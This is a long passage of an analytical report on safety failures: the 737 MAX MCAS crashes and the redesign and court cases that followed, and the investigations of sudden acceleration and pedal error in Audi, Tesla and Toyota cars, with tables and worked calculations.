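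The movement also did not look much like a runaway. It stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch and did not resume for five seconds. Pilots of the 737 were used to seeing the trim wheel turn on its own during manual flight, because the speed trim system routinely turns it. Boeing had some evidence of slow reactions as early as 2012. In a simulator that year, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

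The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. Three flights are a small sample, but they are strong evidence against the assumptions. Even the crew from Denpasar, who landed the plane, went through several activations before using the switches, although they had an extra pilot and a captain with time to watch the trim wheel.

The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a failure could produce, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and to write those methods into its rules. It also called for standards for cockpit systems that help pilots find the most urgent problem among several alerts, and for a requirement to install such systems.

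Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the training course. It expected the runaway procedure to cover a failure whatever its cause, and it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the NG to the MAX without simulator training. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The group, which decided what training pilots would need, had then left MCAS out of its report on that training.

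### The dispute over the crews

The Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors, according to Molloy (2019) in *Lion Air Flight 610*, who summarised their finding as an accident that began with Boeing but would not have happened without other failures. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that the KNKT had told victims' families about errors in the aircraft's design and a lack of guidance on control-system failures. The committee also examined the faulty sensor, the incomplete report after the flight from Denpasar and how the pilots worked together. Its account of the first officer's training included an instructor's 2016 note about difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight.

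Ethiopia's investigators gave MCAS as the only probable cause. In wording reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, they blamed repeated nose-down inputs caused by a false angle-of-attack reading and called the activation "unrecoverable".

The NTSB and France's BEA, which had assisted the inquiry, objected. Ethiopia had left the NTSB's comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself, a step it called unusual. The BEA's *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023) followed a week later. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reported that both agencies considered the omission a breach of international investigation rules.

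The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause. But it argued that the crew could still have recovered by following the procedures in place at the time, and that the airline had not prepared its pilots well enough to use them. The BEA thought that poor coordination between the pilots had played a part even before MCAS activated. Both agencies believed that a bird had probably struck the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault.

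"Unrecoverable" is too strong for the first minute of the emergency. The electric trim was working, and the captain could have used it to bring the aircraft back into trim before switching off the motor, as the directive allowed. The word fits the later part of the flight better, when the aircraft was very fast and the trim wheel would not turn. The NTSB's argument in 2022 is compatible with its findings in 2019. A well-prepared crew may recover from a failure, but an engineer cannot assume that most crews will do so while a stick shaker and several warnings distract them. The Ethiopian pilots had identified the right switches within a minute, but they died because they had not finished trimming the aircraft before using them.

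Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told AviationPros that he had no doubt MCAS "played a major role". He also thought Boeing deserved the public criticism it received.

### The redesign

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again on 18 November 2020. It required these changes to MCAS:

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor | MCAS does not act if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
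| The pilot's trim switch reset MCAS | MCAS acts once, and cannot act again until the angle of attack has fallen |
| Each activation had a limit, but the total did not | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough elevator to control the nose |

The new software turns MCAS off when the two sensors disagree, because two readings alone cannot show which sensor is right. Losing MCAS matters little, since pilots rarely need it. The readings differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302, so the new software would have kept MCAS off on both flights.

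The comparison would not detect two sensors frozen at the same angle, as happened on the Lufthansa A321. The crew would then depend on the other two changes: MCAS could move the stabilizer only once, and Boeing said the pilot could always override the movement with the control column.

The FAA also had Boeing make the "AOA DISAGREE" message work on every MAX, separate some of the trim wiring, and add or revise eight emergency procedures. Pilots had to complete special training. During the review, engineers found another flight control computer fault that could have moved the stabilizer and required a quick response from the pilots. The fault was extremely unlikely, but the FAA decided that safe flight after a stabilizer failure should not depend on how quickly the crew performed an emergency procedure. This was stricter than the original certification, which had relied on pilots responding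 promptly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and shuts down a wrong trim command.

### The certification law and the court cases

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law limits the FAA's power to let a manufacturer's own staff approve critical design features. The FAA must first check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also use realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing airliner, and tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

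The law also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, by then. In December 2022 Congress exempted them and in return required more safety features across the MAX fleet, including another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker.

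US prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots, was the only person to stand trial over the MAX, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, rejected the plea deal that December. The Justice Department then agreed not to prosecute in return for fines, compensation and safety spending worth about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the department's request, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Relatives of the victims asked a federal appeals court to overturn the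 dismissal.

Boeing has settled most of the families' civil claims. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensation in the Ethiopian case, which left juries to decide only the amounts. The first of these claims to reach a verdict did so in November 2025, when a Chicago jury awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant who died on flight 302.

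## Sudden acceleration and the wrong pedal, from Audi to Tesla

The flight recorders of the crashed 737 MAXs showed that software had moved the stabilizer without a command from the pilots. In the 1980s, thousands of American drivers reported that their cars had also acted without a command. They said that when they shifted out of park, the engine went to full power and the brakes seemed not to work. Their cars had no recorders, and investigators concluded that most of the drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Modern cars record pedal use, and Tesla's data point to the same error, but critics object that the data come from the same computer that is suspected of causing the acceleration.

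### The Audi 5000 and the 1989 study

The Audi 5000, a German luxury saloon, had an unusually high rate of complaints, and reports linked it to about 700 accidents and six deaths. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* interviewed drivers who had sued Audi and showed a 5000 apparently accelerating by itself. CBS did not tell viewers that an expert witness from one of the lawsuits had drilled into the transmission and fed it compressed air. Audi's annual US sales fell from 74,061 in 1985 to 12,283 in 1991.

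The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, had opened more than 100 investigations of sudden acceleration over 15 years. In 1987 it asked a government laboratory, the Transportation Systems Center, for an independent review. The resulting report, *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989), defined sudden acceleration as an unintended, high-power acceleration from a standstill or very low speed, "accompanied by an apparent loss of braking effectiveness". An explanation therefore had to account for both the high engine power and the apparent loss of braking.

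The researchers studied ten cars, including two versions of the Audi. These cars needed a wide-open throttle to produce high power. Only the driver's foot or the cruise control could open it that far, although a damaged linkage or a floor mat could hold it open. The engine computers controlled the fuel but did not move the throttle.

The team ran Audi cruise controls for months in a chamber under varying temperatures, power supplies and radio interference. The radio signals mostly closed the throttle briefly, and no disturbance opened it significantly. To explain sudden acceleration in nearly all recent designs, two or more parts would have had to fail together and then work normally again when a mechanic tested them. One older Audi unit could open the throttle after a single failure, but the researchers knew of no case in which it had. Pressing the brake also disengaged the cruise control.

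Investigators could open the throttle of an early Audi 5000 by deliberately pressurising passages in its transmission, much as the television demonstration had done. They found no plausible way for that pressure to arise by itself. Audi later replaced the linkage that made this possible, but the complaint rate did not fall.

### Brakes against an open throttle

Every car tested stayed still at full throttle if the driver was already pressing the brake firmly. In another test, drivers accelerated at full throttle for two seconds and then pressed the brake with a force of 60 pounds, or 27 kilograms. The longest stopping distances for four of the cars show how much the engine mattered:

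| Car | Throttle closed while braking | Throttle open while braking |
|---|---|---|
| Audi 5000, 1984 | 4.2 m | 4.6 m |
| Buick Electra | 4.9 m | 7.3 m |
| Mercedes 300E | 4.5 m | 15.5 m |
| Chevrolet Camaro Z28 | 6.8 m | 25.0 m |

The average deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. The Camaro was doing 8.0 metres a second in the closed-throttle test and 8.9 in the other:

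8.0² ÷ (2 × 6.8) ≈ 4.7 m/s²

8.9² ÷ (2 × 25.0) ≈ 1.6 m/s²

The open throttle cancelled about two-thirds of the Camaro's braking. The engine's push caused part of this loss. An open throttle also reduces the vacuum that most brake boosters use, so the booster gives the driver less help. In reverse at 30 miles an hour, some powerful rear-wheel-drive cars needed 175 pounds or more of pedal force to stop in the shortest distance, a force that about half of women could not exert. A driver whose throttle had stuck open could therefore honestly say that the brakes were useless even though they were working.

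That explanation fits the Audi poorly. The car had front-wheel drive and a hydraulic brake booster that did not depend on engine vacuum, and it stopped almost as quickly with the throttle open as with it closed. A driver who pressed the brake firmly should have stopped within a few metres.

Pollard and Sussman found no way for brakes to fail temporarily and then recover without leaving evidence. Where investigators found no sign of a stuck throttle or cruise-control fault, Pollard and Sussman called it an "inescapable conclusion" that the driver had pressed the accelerator, instead of the brake or along with it. Belt (2025) disputes their reasoning about the brakes in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*. Pollard and Sussman reached their conclusion by ruling out alternatives, so a fault they had not thought of could weaken it. But that fault would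 have to open the throttle, defeat the brakes and leave no trace of either.

### A small surge and a startled driver

The Audi did have an electronic fault. A valve called the idle stabilizer let air past the closed throttle to keep the engine running smoothly. In some cars it opened too far, causing an acceleration of almost 0.3 g that faded in less than two seconds. If the acceleration fell evenly from 0.3 g to zero over two seconds, the car would reach about 11 kilometres an hour and travel about 4 metres. That is enough to hit a garage wall, but far short of the long full-power runs that drivers described. Audi replaced the valves in a recall.

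Pollard and Sussman thought such a surge could also startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. They cited three experiments in which researchers triggered unexpected engine power while volunteers drove. Four of the 331 volunteers pressed the accelerator by mistake, one of them so hard that the experimenter had to switch off the engine. At that error rate, about 1 per cent, a fault that surprises many thousands of drivers would cause crashes. The driver and the car both contribute to such crashes, and a mechanic who finds only a minor idle fault may wrongly dismiss it.

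Pedal layout also mattered. The team measured 17 cars and found that those with many complaints tended to have the brake and accelerator close together, at similar heights when pressed. A driver could press both with one foot and feel much the same resistance as from the brake alone. The Honda Civic had a similar layout without many complaints, perhaps because its engine was less powerful or because engine noise warned the driver sooner.

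### Why drivers press harder and report braking

In 1989, the psychologist Richard Schmidt proposed that a driver can correctly decide to brake but still hit the accelerator, because small variations in the force and timing of the leg muscles send the foot slightly off course. The driver can't detect the mistake from the plan alone, because the plan was to brake.

*Cars gone wild* (Schmidt and Young, 2010) describes how a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake presses harder when the car moves. This makes the car go faster, and the driver presses harder still. A panicking driver may not work out the cause in the few seconds before the crash. Releasing the pedal would stop the acceleration, but a driver who believes it is the brake has reason to keep pressing.

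Pollard and Sussman suggested several reasons why a sober, honest driver might later insist on having braked. An overloaded brain may remember the command it gave to the leg and ignore the feedback about where the foot went. Some drivers had head injuries that erased their memory of the moments before the crash, and they may have filled the gap with what they normally do. Memory may also change to protect a driver's self-respect. Nobody could test these hypotheses on the drivers in question, but they are a reason to treat a driver's certainty as weak evidence about which pedal the foot was on.

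In *Pedal Errors in Late-Model Automobiles*, Tomerlin and Vernoy (1990) recorded 26 pedal errors in tests with stationary cars, 14 of them typical of unintended acceleration. They saw only one more in road tests.

### What the shift interlock changed

Audi began fitting its cars with a shift interlock, which keeps the selector in park until the driver presses the brake. Between September 1986 and November 1988, cars with the device had a complaint rate about 60 per cent lower than those without it, according to Pollard and Sussman. They thought it helped by stopping drivers from engaging a gear with a foot on the accelerator and by giving them constant practice in finding the brake.

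Schmidt and Young treated this decline as a crucial test, because a lock on the selector doesn't repair an engine or a throttle. The decline is strong evidence against the drivers' claim that they had been pressing the brake all along, since the interlock would not have helped them if their brakes had failed. It is weaker evidence against mechanical causes in general. If a fault opened the throttle just as the driver selected a gear, the interlock would still help, because the driver's foot would already be on the brake.

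The interlock also protects only drivers who are shifting out of park. Schmidt and Young searched North Carolina police reports from 1979 to 1995 and found 3,740 crashes caused by pedal errors. Only 39 other crashes matched the government's definition of sudden acceleration at start-up, and none of those drivers blamed themselves. In about three-quarters of the 3,740, the driver's foot slipped off the brake, and in the rest it went straight to the wrong pedal. Most of the drivers were not in a hurry.

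Schmidt and Young even suggested that pedal errors might explain essentially all cases, including the surge of reports in 2009 and 2010, when investigators were examining floor mats and throttle software in Toyotas. Their data can't support that, because they selected the 3,740 crashes from reports that already described a pedal error. The sample shows that such errors are common, but not what caused a crash in which the driver denies making one. Safety Research & Strategies (2012), a critic of NHTSA's work on the subject, pointed out that Schmidt had been employed by Exponent, a consulting firm that has worked for carmakers.

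### Who makes the error, and where

*Pedal Application Errors* (NHTSA, 2012), a larger study, drew on crash databases, news reports and case studies. It found 899 pedal-error crashes in the news and more than 2,400 in North Carolina's records. Drivers aged 16 to 20 and those aged 76 or over had the most crashes relative to their numbers. Earlier simulator studies had linked pedal errors to age and to poor executive function, the mental control of attention and action.

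Nearly two-thirds of the drivers in these crashes were women, although men make up about 60 per cent of drivers in all crashes, according to Claims Journal (2012). NHTSA suggested that this might be because shorter drivers fit their cars less well, or because women drive more often in the car parks where many of these crashes happen. Safety Research & Strategies objected that the study relied mostly on raw numbers. Without knowing how often men and women park, we can't tell whether women are more likely than men to press the wrong pedal each time they do.

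The studies also differ on location. NHTSA stressed commercial car parks, but Schmidt and Young classed only 7.5 per cent of their crashes as parking accidents. They admitted that some of the others might also have been parking accidents, and they could not classify the circumstances of 1,641 crashes from the police accounts. The worst case NHTSA cited happened on a street in Santa Monica, California, where an elderly man drove through a farmers' market in 2003, killing 10 people and injuring 63, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012).

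### Tesla and the recorded pedal

In an electric car the computer controls the motor directly, so the 1989 argument that only the driver's foot or the cruise control could produce full power no longer holds. But the car stores data on its pedals, speed and steering.

In December 2019 Brian Sparks asked NHTSA to recall Tesla's cars. EVXL's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Unintended Acceleration Petition, Finds No Evidence of a Defect* (2026) describes him as a well-known short-seller of Tesla shares. He eventually cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes. NHTSA refused, and its *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2021) explains why. The agency examined 217 crashes and had data for 118. In 97 per cent of the sudden-acceleration crashes it reviewed, the accelerator had reached at least 85 per cent of its travel. The data showed no braking in 90 per cent of them and braking less than a second before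 impact in the rest. About half happened in the driver's first six months with the car.

One driver said that her Model 3 had stopped and was waiting for the garage door to open when it accelerated into her house. Video from the car's camera showed that the car had never stopped, and the log showed it turning into the driveway at about 5 miles an hour. The accelerator went from zero to 88 per cent in about a second and back to zero, and the brake came on about 0.4 seconds before impact.

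Ronald Belt, who has published several electronic theories of sudden acceleration, blamed this crash on a faulty brake-light switch. He relied on a crash-recorder report in which Tesla's software had reversed the sign of the acceleration, so speeding up looked like slowing down. NHTSA noticed that the recorded acceleration contradicted the recorded speed in this report and in those from several other Model 3 crashes, and Tesla confirmed the error. The crash recorder also did not register the late braking, which the log had recorded.

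### What the pedal data prove

A car's log records what the computer received from the pedal's sensors, which may differ from what the driver's foot did. Belt (2023), in *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Unintended Acceleration*, argued for an electrical fault as the cause. According to Carscoops, his central objection to the log evidence was that if the computer registers a voltage spike as a press of the pedal, it will also log a press, and the data would then contradict a driver who had not pressed the pedal.

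Tesla's main protection against this is a pair of sensors whose voltages keep a fixed ratio. In an example with invented numbers, they give 1.0 and 0.5 volts when the pedal is released and 4.0 and 2.0 when it is fully pressed. If a spike adds 2 volts to each while the pedal is released, they give 3.0 and 2.5. The ratio is wrong, so a separate processor cuts the motor's power. But a fault that tripled both voltages would produce 3.0 and 1.5, which look like a pedal pressed two-thirds of the way down.

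A fault of that kind would have to affect something the two sensors share. Belt wrote that one chip on the Model 3 board supplies regulated voltages to the processor, the pedal sensors and the motor's position sensor. NHTSA had rejected an earlier version of his theory based on circuit information from Tesla, which showed separate supplies for the pedal and motor sensors. An independent laboratory could settle the disagreement by testing the board. Even if Belt is right about the chip, he would have to show that a disturbance there can imitate a nearly full press of the pedal.

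Evidence that doesn't depend on the accelerator signal also favours pedal error. Tesla's hydraulic brakes are separate from the motor controls, and a driver pressing the brake should leave a record of brake pressure and slow the car. For the defect theory to explain most of these crashes, the car would have to produce a false accelerator signal while the brakes failed and their sensors didn't register the driver pressing the pedal. NHTSA checked the service histories of 204 cars and found only two relevant faults. One was a broken pedal sensor, apparently damaged by the force of the driver's foot during the crash.

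The evidence for pedal error is very strong in the crashes with data, although the log stored the pedal position only once a second and most of the crashes ended within three seconds. For the 99 crashes without data, NHTSA relied on their similarity to the others. A camera pointed at the driver's feet would provide evidence independent of the car's computer.

### The argument about one-pedal driving

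In March 2023 Costas Lakafossis, a Greek engineer and accident investigator, petitioned NHTSA on different grounds. According to *Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition Denied*, he accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but argued that Tesla's controls made them more likely to do so. When a Tesla driver eases off the accelerator, the motor acts as a generator and slows the car, a process called regenerative braking. The driver can often stop without touching the brake, and so gets less practice moving a foot to it.

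Lakafossis wanted Tesla to make drivers take their foot off the pedals occasionally and use the brake to come to a complete stop. He also asked for an interlock that would require drivers to press the brake to shift from drive to reverse, according to NHTSA (2023). The interlock would extend the Audi remedy to manoeuvres in which the selector never passes through park.

NHTSA denied the petition on 18 March 2026, in a decision covering 2,259,157 cars. *Defect Petition Interlock Request* (2026) gives three main reasons. Most makers of electric cars offer one-pedal driving. Only a handful of collisions might have matched the petition's claim, and in those the cars had responded correctly to their drivers. The agency also knew of no evidence that the proposed interlock would have prevented the crashes.

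The first two reasons do not fully answer Lakafossis. A feature can encourage mistakes in many makes of car, and he had never claimed that the cars disobeyed their drivers. Pollard and Sussman had treated pedal layout as a contributor to driver error, so NHTSA had a precedent for asking his question. The lack of evidence is a better reason for refusing to recall more than two million cars. To support a recall, researchers would need to compare how often drivers make pedal errors with and without one-pedal driving, allowing for age and experience with the car. The high share of crashes in the first six months suggests that unfamiliarity matters, but that share would also be high if one-pedal driving made no difference.

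The refusal did not end NHTSA's work on the subject. InsideEVs reported that a separate investigation of unintended acceleration in Teslas was still open.

### Devices that limit the acceleration

Many cars have a brake override, which cuts power when the driver presses both pedals but cannot help a driver who presses only the accelerator. Pedal-error systems detect a sudden, hard press of the accelerator when an obstacle is close ahead or behind, and then cut the power or apply the brakes.

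Tesla's version activated in about 13 per cent of the crashes for which NHTSA reviewed logs. Its original design worked only when the car was heading straight for the obstacle, but in most of the crashes the driver was turning the wheel sharply. The 13 per cent figure understates the software's value because the sample excludes any crashes it prevented.

A United Nations regulation on "acceleration control for pedal error", No. 175, came into force in June 2025. It sets a common test in which a car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the driver presses the accelerator fully. The car must stop short or hit the obstacle at a much lower speed than it would without the system. The regulation does not itself oblige countries to require such systems. Japan will require them on new models of passenger cars with automatic transmission from September 2028, and on imported models a year later.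 In *Availability of Pedaling Depth Monitor for Preventing Unintended Acceleration*, Tsuchiya, Kuwada and colleagues link the growing problem in Japan to an ageing population.

The test covers a driver who presses the wrong pedal in front of a shop or a garage wall, but not one whose foot slips off the brake in moving traffic. Drivers sometimes need to accelerate hard, for example to clear a railway crossing, so a system that blocked every sudden press of the accelerator would create a new danger.

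## Toyota, 2009 to 2014: was the throttle software at fault?

A Lexus ES 350 crashed near San Diego, California, on 28 August 2009, killing the driver, an off-duty highway patrol officer, and his three passengers. He had braked so long and hard that the heat severely damaged the brakes, whereas most of the Audi and Tesla drivers who reported sudden acceleration had probably pressed the wrong pedal.

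A rubber floor mat had trapped the accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011). The car was on loan from a dealer. Its mat was unsecured, and it was too long because it was meant for a different Lexus model. The fire after the crash had fused the mat to the pedal. Three days before the crash, another customer had complained that the mat had trapped the pedal in the same car.

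Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, then recalled more than seven million vehicles for trapped and sticking pedals. Critics thought the recalls had missed another cause, a fault in the electronics that controlled the throttle. In 2011 NASA reported finding no evidence that such a fault had caused the accelerations owners described. In 2013, after software experts had criticised the system in court, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash.

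### The recalls for mats and pedals

Toyota had first recalled the rubber mats in 2007. Lexus drivers had reported pressing the accelerator hard to overtake or join a motorway, then lifting their foot and finding the car still at full power. Some had travelled miles before regaining control. In most earlier complaints to NHTSA, by contrast, the car had surged while the driver was parking.

After the San Diego crash, NHTSA decided that replacing mats was not enough and pressed Toyota to change the pedal. In October 2009 the company recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape or replace the pedal, and it added 1.1 million in January 2010. The shape of the floor also mattered because, from the 2007 model year, the Camry had foam under the carpet in front of the driver but none behind the accelerator, leaving a gap into which the pedal could push a loose mat.

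On 21 January 2010 Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them for the second time, because friction inside the pedal could make it return slowly or stay partly pressed. In both the floor mat and sticking pedal cases, the electronics responded correctly to the pedal's position, but the pedal was no longer where the driver wanted it. A recall that February, for the brakes of the Prius and other hybrids, concerned a different fault.

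### Why braking might not stop the car

An open throttle reduces the vacuum that the brake booster needs, as Pollard and Sussman had noted in 1989. A reservoir stores enough for one full press of the brake pedal, but the engine cannot refill it while the throttle is wide open. A driver who pumps the brakes can lose the booster's help by the second or third press.

NHTSA measured how hard a driver had to press to hold a stationary Camry at full throttle. With vacuum, the tested cars needed between 15 and 43.6 pounds (7 to 20 kilograms). Without it, they needed between 86.7 and 268.2 pounds (39 to 122 kilograms). Comparing the highest figures gives:

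268.2 ÷ 43.6 ≈ 6.2

A driver who had pumped the brakes therefore had to press about six times as hard, and NHTSA considered the upper figure beyond what a driver could reasonably manage. A fast car is even harder to stop, because it has almost three times as much kinetic energy at 100 miles an hour as at 60, and prolonged braking against the engine overheats the pads until they lose their grip. But in NHTSA's tests from 65 miles an hour at full throttle, Camrys with vacuum stopped or almost stopped when the driver braked firmly and continuously.

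The driver could also have cut the engine's power, but the ES 350 made this hard to do in a panic. It had a start button instead of a key, which the driver had to hold down for about three seconds to stop the engine while the car was moving. The gear selector followed a zigzag slot, which could make neutral hard to find. The car also had no brake override, so pressing the brake did not close the throttle. Toyota added an override to the recalled models that had start buttons.

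### How the electronic throttle worked

Toyota introduced its electronic throttle on the Camry in the 2002 model year. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes the version on the 2005 Camry. The main processor calculates the throttle angle from the signals of two pedal sensors. If the throttle motor loses power, springs return the throttle to 6.5 degrees, slightly wider than the engine needs to idle. The throttle is fully open at 84 degrees.

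Cruise control, idle control and other functions can also open the throttle, but Toyota limited how far or how hard they could open it. Only the accelerator signal can open it fully and keep it there.

A second processor, the monitor, checks that the main one is working and can cut the power to the throttle motor. It does not calculate the throttle angle for itself and compare the two results. The system has several responses to a fault:

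| What the system detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| One pedal sensor has failed | Limits the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle |
| Both pedal sensors have failed | Keeps the engine at idle |
| The throttle is not at the commanded angle | Cuts power to the motor, so the springs close the throttle to 6.5 degrees |
| Either pedal sensor shows the pedal released, but the engine is above 2,500 revolutions a minute | Cuts the fuel |
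| It cannot control the engine safely | Stops the engine |

Engineers call the limited mode in the first row "limp home" because it lets the driver reach a garage. The fuel cut works at any throttle angle, so it protects against many faults in the throttle itself. But the main processor carries out the fuel cut, so a software failure there could both open the throttle and disable this protection.

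To catch a bad pedal signal, Toyota set the second sensor's voltage about 0.8 volts above the first. The computer records a fault if the difference falls below about 0.4 volts or rises above about 1.2. The individual voltages in this example are invented:

| Situation | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Difference | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal released | 0.8 V | 1.6 V | 0.8 V | Throttle stays at idle |
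| Pedal half pressed | 2.0 V | 2.8 V | 0.8 V | Throttle opens |
| Pedal released, one signal raised by 2 volts | 2.8 V | 1.6 V | −1.2 V | Fault recorded, limp home |
| Pedal released, both signals raised by 2 volts | 2.8 V | 3.6 V | 0.8 V | Throttle opens, no fault recorded |

In the last row, the computer cannot distinguish the two faults from a driver pressing the pedal. The fuel cut does not help, because neither sensor shows the pedal released.

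### What NASA tested and found

NHTSA asked NASA for help in March 2010, after members of Congress questioned whether the regulator had the expertise to find an electronic defect. NASA's engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry. They examined more than 280,000 lines of its software with automated tools, built models of the throttle functions and fed faults into test rigs. They also examined six Camrys bought from owners who had complained, and exposed them to radio interference well above the levels used in certification. The interference slowed or stalled some of the engines but never made one accelerate.

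The engineers identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle far enough to match the worst complaints without recording a fault. One was the double pedal fault in the table. The other was a failure of the main processor that opened the throttle while the processor kept doing enough of its other tasks to pass the monitor's checks.

The engineers found part of the double fault in a real car. The pedal unit from one owner's Camry contained tin whiskers, hair-thin crystals that grow from tin-plated metal and conduct electricity, and one whisker had connected the two pedal signals. When the engineers reproduced the fault in a 2005 Camry, the limp-home mode did not always work after a restart. The throttle stayed limited if the driver pressed the accelerator quickly, but if the driver pressed it slowly, nothing happened at first and then the car jerked forward. The driver could then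 open the throttle fully. Releasing the pedal always closed the throttle again.

A single whisker therefore could not produce the runaway that owners described, but it left the car more exposed to a second fault. NHTSA found four complaints that involved, or might have involved, such a short circuit. In each case the car had recorded a fault and a garage had replaced the pedal, and none of the four cars had crashed. In 2007 Toyota changed to a different kind of pedal sensor, which was better protected against whiskers, but the computer might not detect some first faults in it. David Gilbert, an engineering professor at Southern Illinois University, had opened the throttle in the laboratory by creating a double fault of this kind.

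NASA and NHTSA had good reason to doubt that double pedal faults were causing the crashes. Such faults escape detection only if the resistances fall within narrow ranges and the faults occur in the right order. If one double fault in 100 met these conditions, garages should see about 99 cars with a recorded fault for every undetected case. Toyota's warranty records for 3.4 million Camrys contained only 465 fault codes of any kind for the pedal signals, or about 14 per 100,000 cars.

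There was no similar check for a software failure. If the software malfunctioned without recording a fault, the warranty records would contain nothing to count. NASA noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool stored the state of the software before an incident.

### What NASA concluded and what officials said

NASA tested and analyzed Toyota's throttle electronics and did not find them to be "a likely cause of large throttle openings" like those in the complaints. It found no proof that the electronics had caused those openings, but wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex electronics and software were free of errors.

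Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, was less careful in the public announcement. He said that "the verdict is in" and that Toyotas had "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration", as Automotive Fleet reported. In the same announcement, published by the US Department of Transportation, Michael Kirsch, who helped lead NASA's team, said only that NASA had "found no evidence" of an electronic malfunction causing large accelerations.

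A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Toyota reported driving 35 million miles in system tests between 2005 and 2010. According to NASA, drivers of all makes typically reported about one unintended acceleration for every 1.4 billion miles. At that rate, the expected number of events in Toyota's tests was:

35,000,000 ÷ 1,400,000,000 = 0.025

Even if drivers reported only one event in ten, the figure would be 0.25. Test drivers would most likely have seen no events, whether the cause was the electronics or anything else.

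Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how the two agencies had reached their conclusions. When NHTSA released its report in February 2011, it blacked out parts of the material as confidential. It restored some of those parts in April.

### Event recorders and complaints

NHTSA's separate investigation relied more on crash evidence than on analysis of the cars' electronics. In 2010 its staff inspected 58 Toyotas whose drivers or others had alleged unintended acceleration, and read the cars' event data recorders, which record the last few seconds before a crash. Six of the cars yielded no usable data, and 12 incidents did not involve unintended acceleration. In one of the remaining 40, a floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal, and the recorder showed the pedal held steadily at a high setting with the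 brake on.

NHTSA attributed the other 39 incidents to pedal misapplication. In 29, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the brake came on only in the last second or so. In 35, the driver had held the accelerator down or pressed it harder. Most of these incidents began at 15 miles an hour or less, and 24 involved parking.

This is strong evidence that pedal error was common, but it cannot exclude a rare electronic fault. If electronic faults caused 7.2 per cent of such crashes, a random sample of 40 would still contain none of them about one time in 20:

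(1 − 0.072)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05

The sample was not random either. NHTSA chose cars whose recorders could store data from before a crash. The 2005 Camry's recorder could not, so the inspections provided no such data for the model whose software NASA had studied most closely. Like Tesla's logs, the recorders depended on the cars' own pedal signals, although NHTSA checked the readings against independent instruments on a test track and against the physical evidence from each crash.

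The complaints were a poor guide to how often cars malfunctioned. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received reports of 75 fatal incidents with 93 deaths, but 64 of the reports had arrived after the October 2009 recall, and some described crashes from years earlier. The cars in 22 of the 75 incidents had no electronic throttle. NHTSA had confirmed a mechanical cause in only one of the 75, the San Diego crash, and in one other fatal crash that nobody had reported to the agency in a complaint. A floor mat had trapped the pedal in both crashes.

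NHTSA had also asked the National Academy of Sciences to review unintended acceleration across the industry. In 2012, a committee of the academies' National Research Council reported that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's throttle. But the committee was troubled that NHTSA had been unable to answer public concerns convincingly, and recommended that the agency obtain more expertise in electronics and require event recorders in all new cars. The committee reviewed the evidence NHTSA and NASA had collected but did not itself examine Toyota's software.

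### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in her 2005 Camry when, by her account, she could not slow it down. She used the parking brake, and the car left long skid marks before it ran into an embankment. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

Two software experts testified against Toyota in October 2013. Michael Barr, an engineer who specialised in software built into machines, had spent many months studying the source code with colleagues. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University criticised how Toyota had designed the system and managed its safety. NASA had not assessed Toyota's process for managing hazards.

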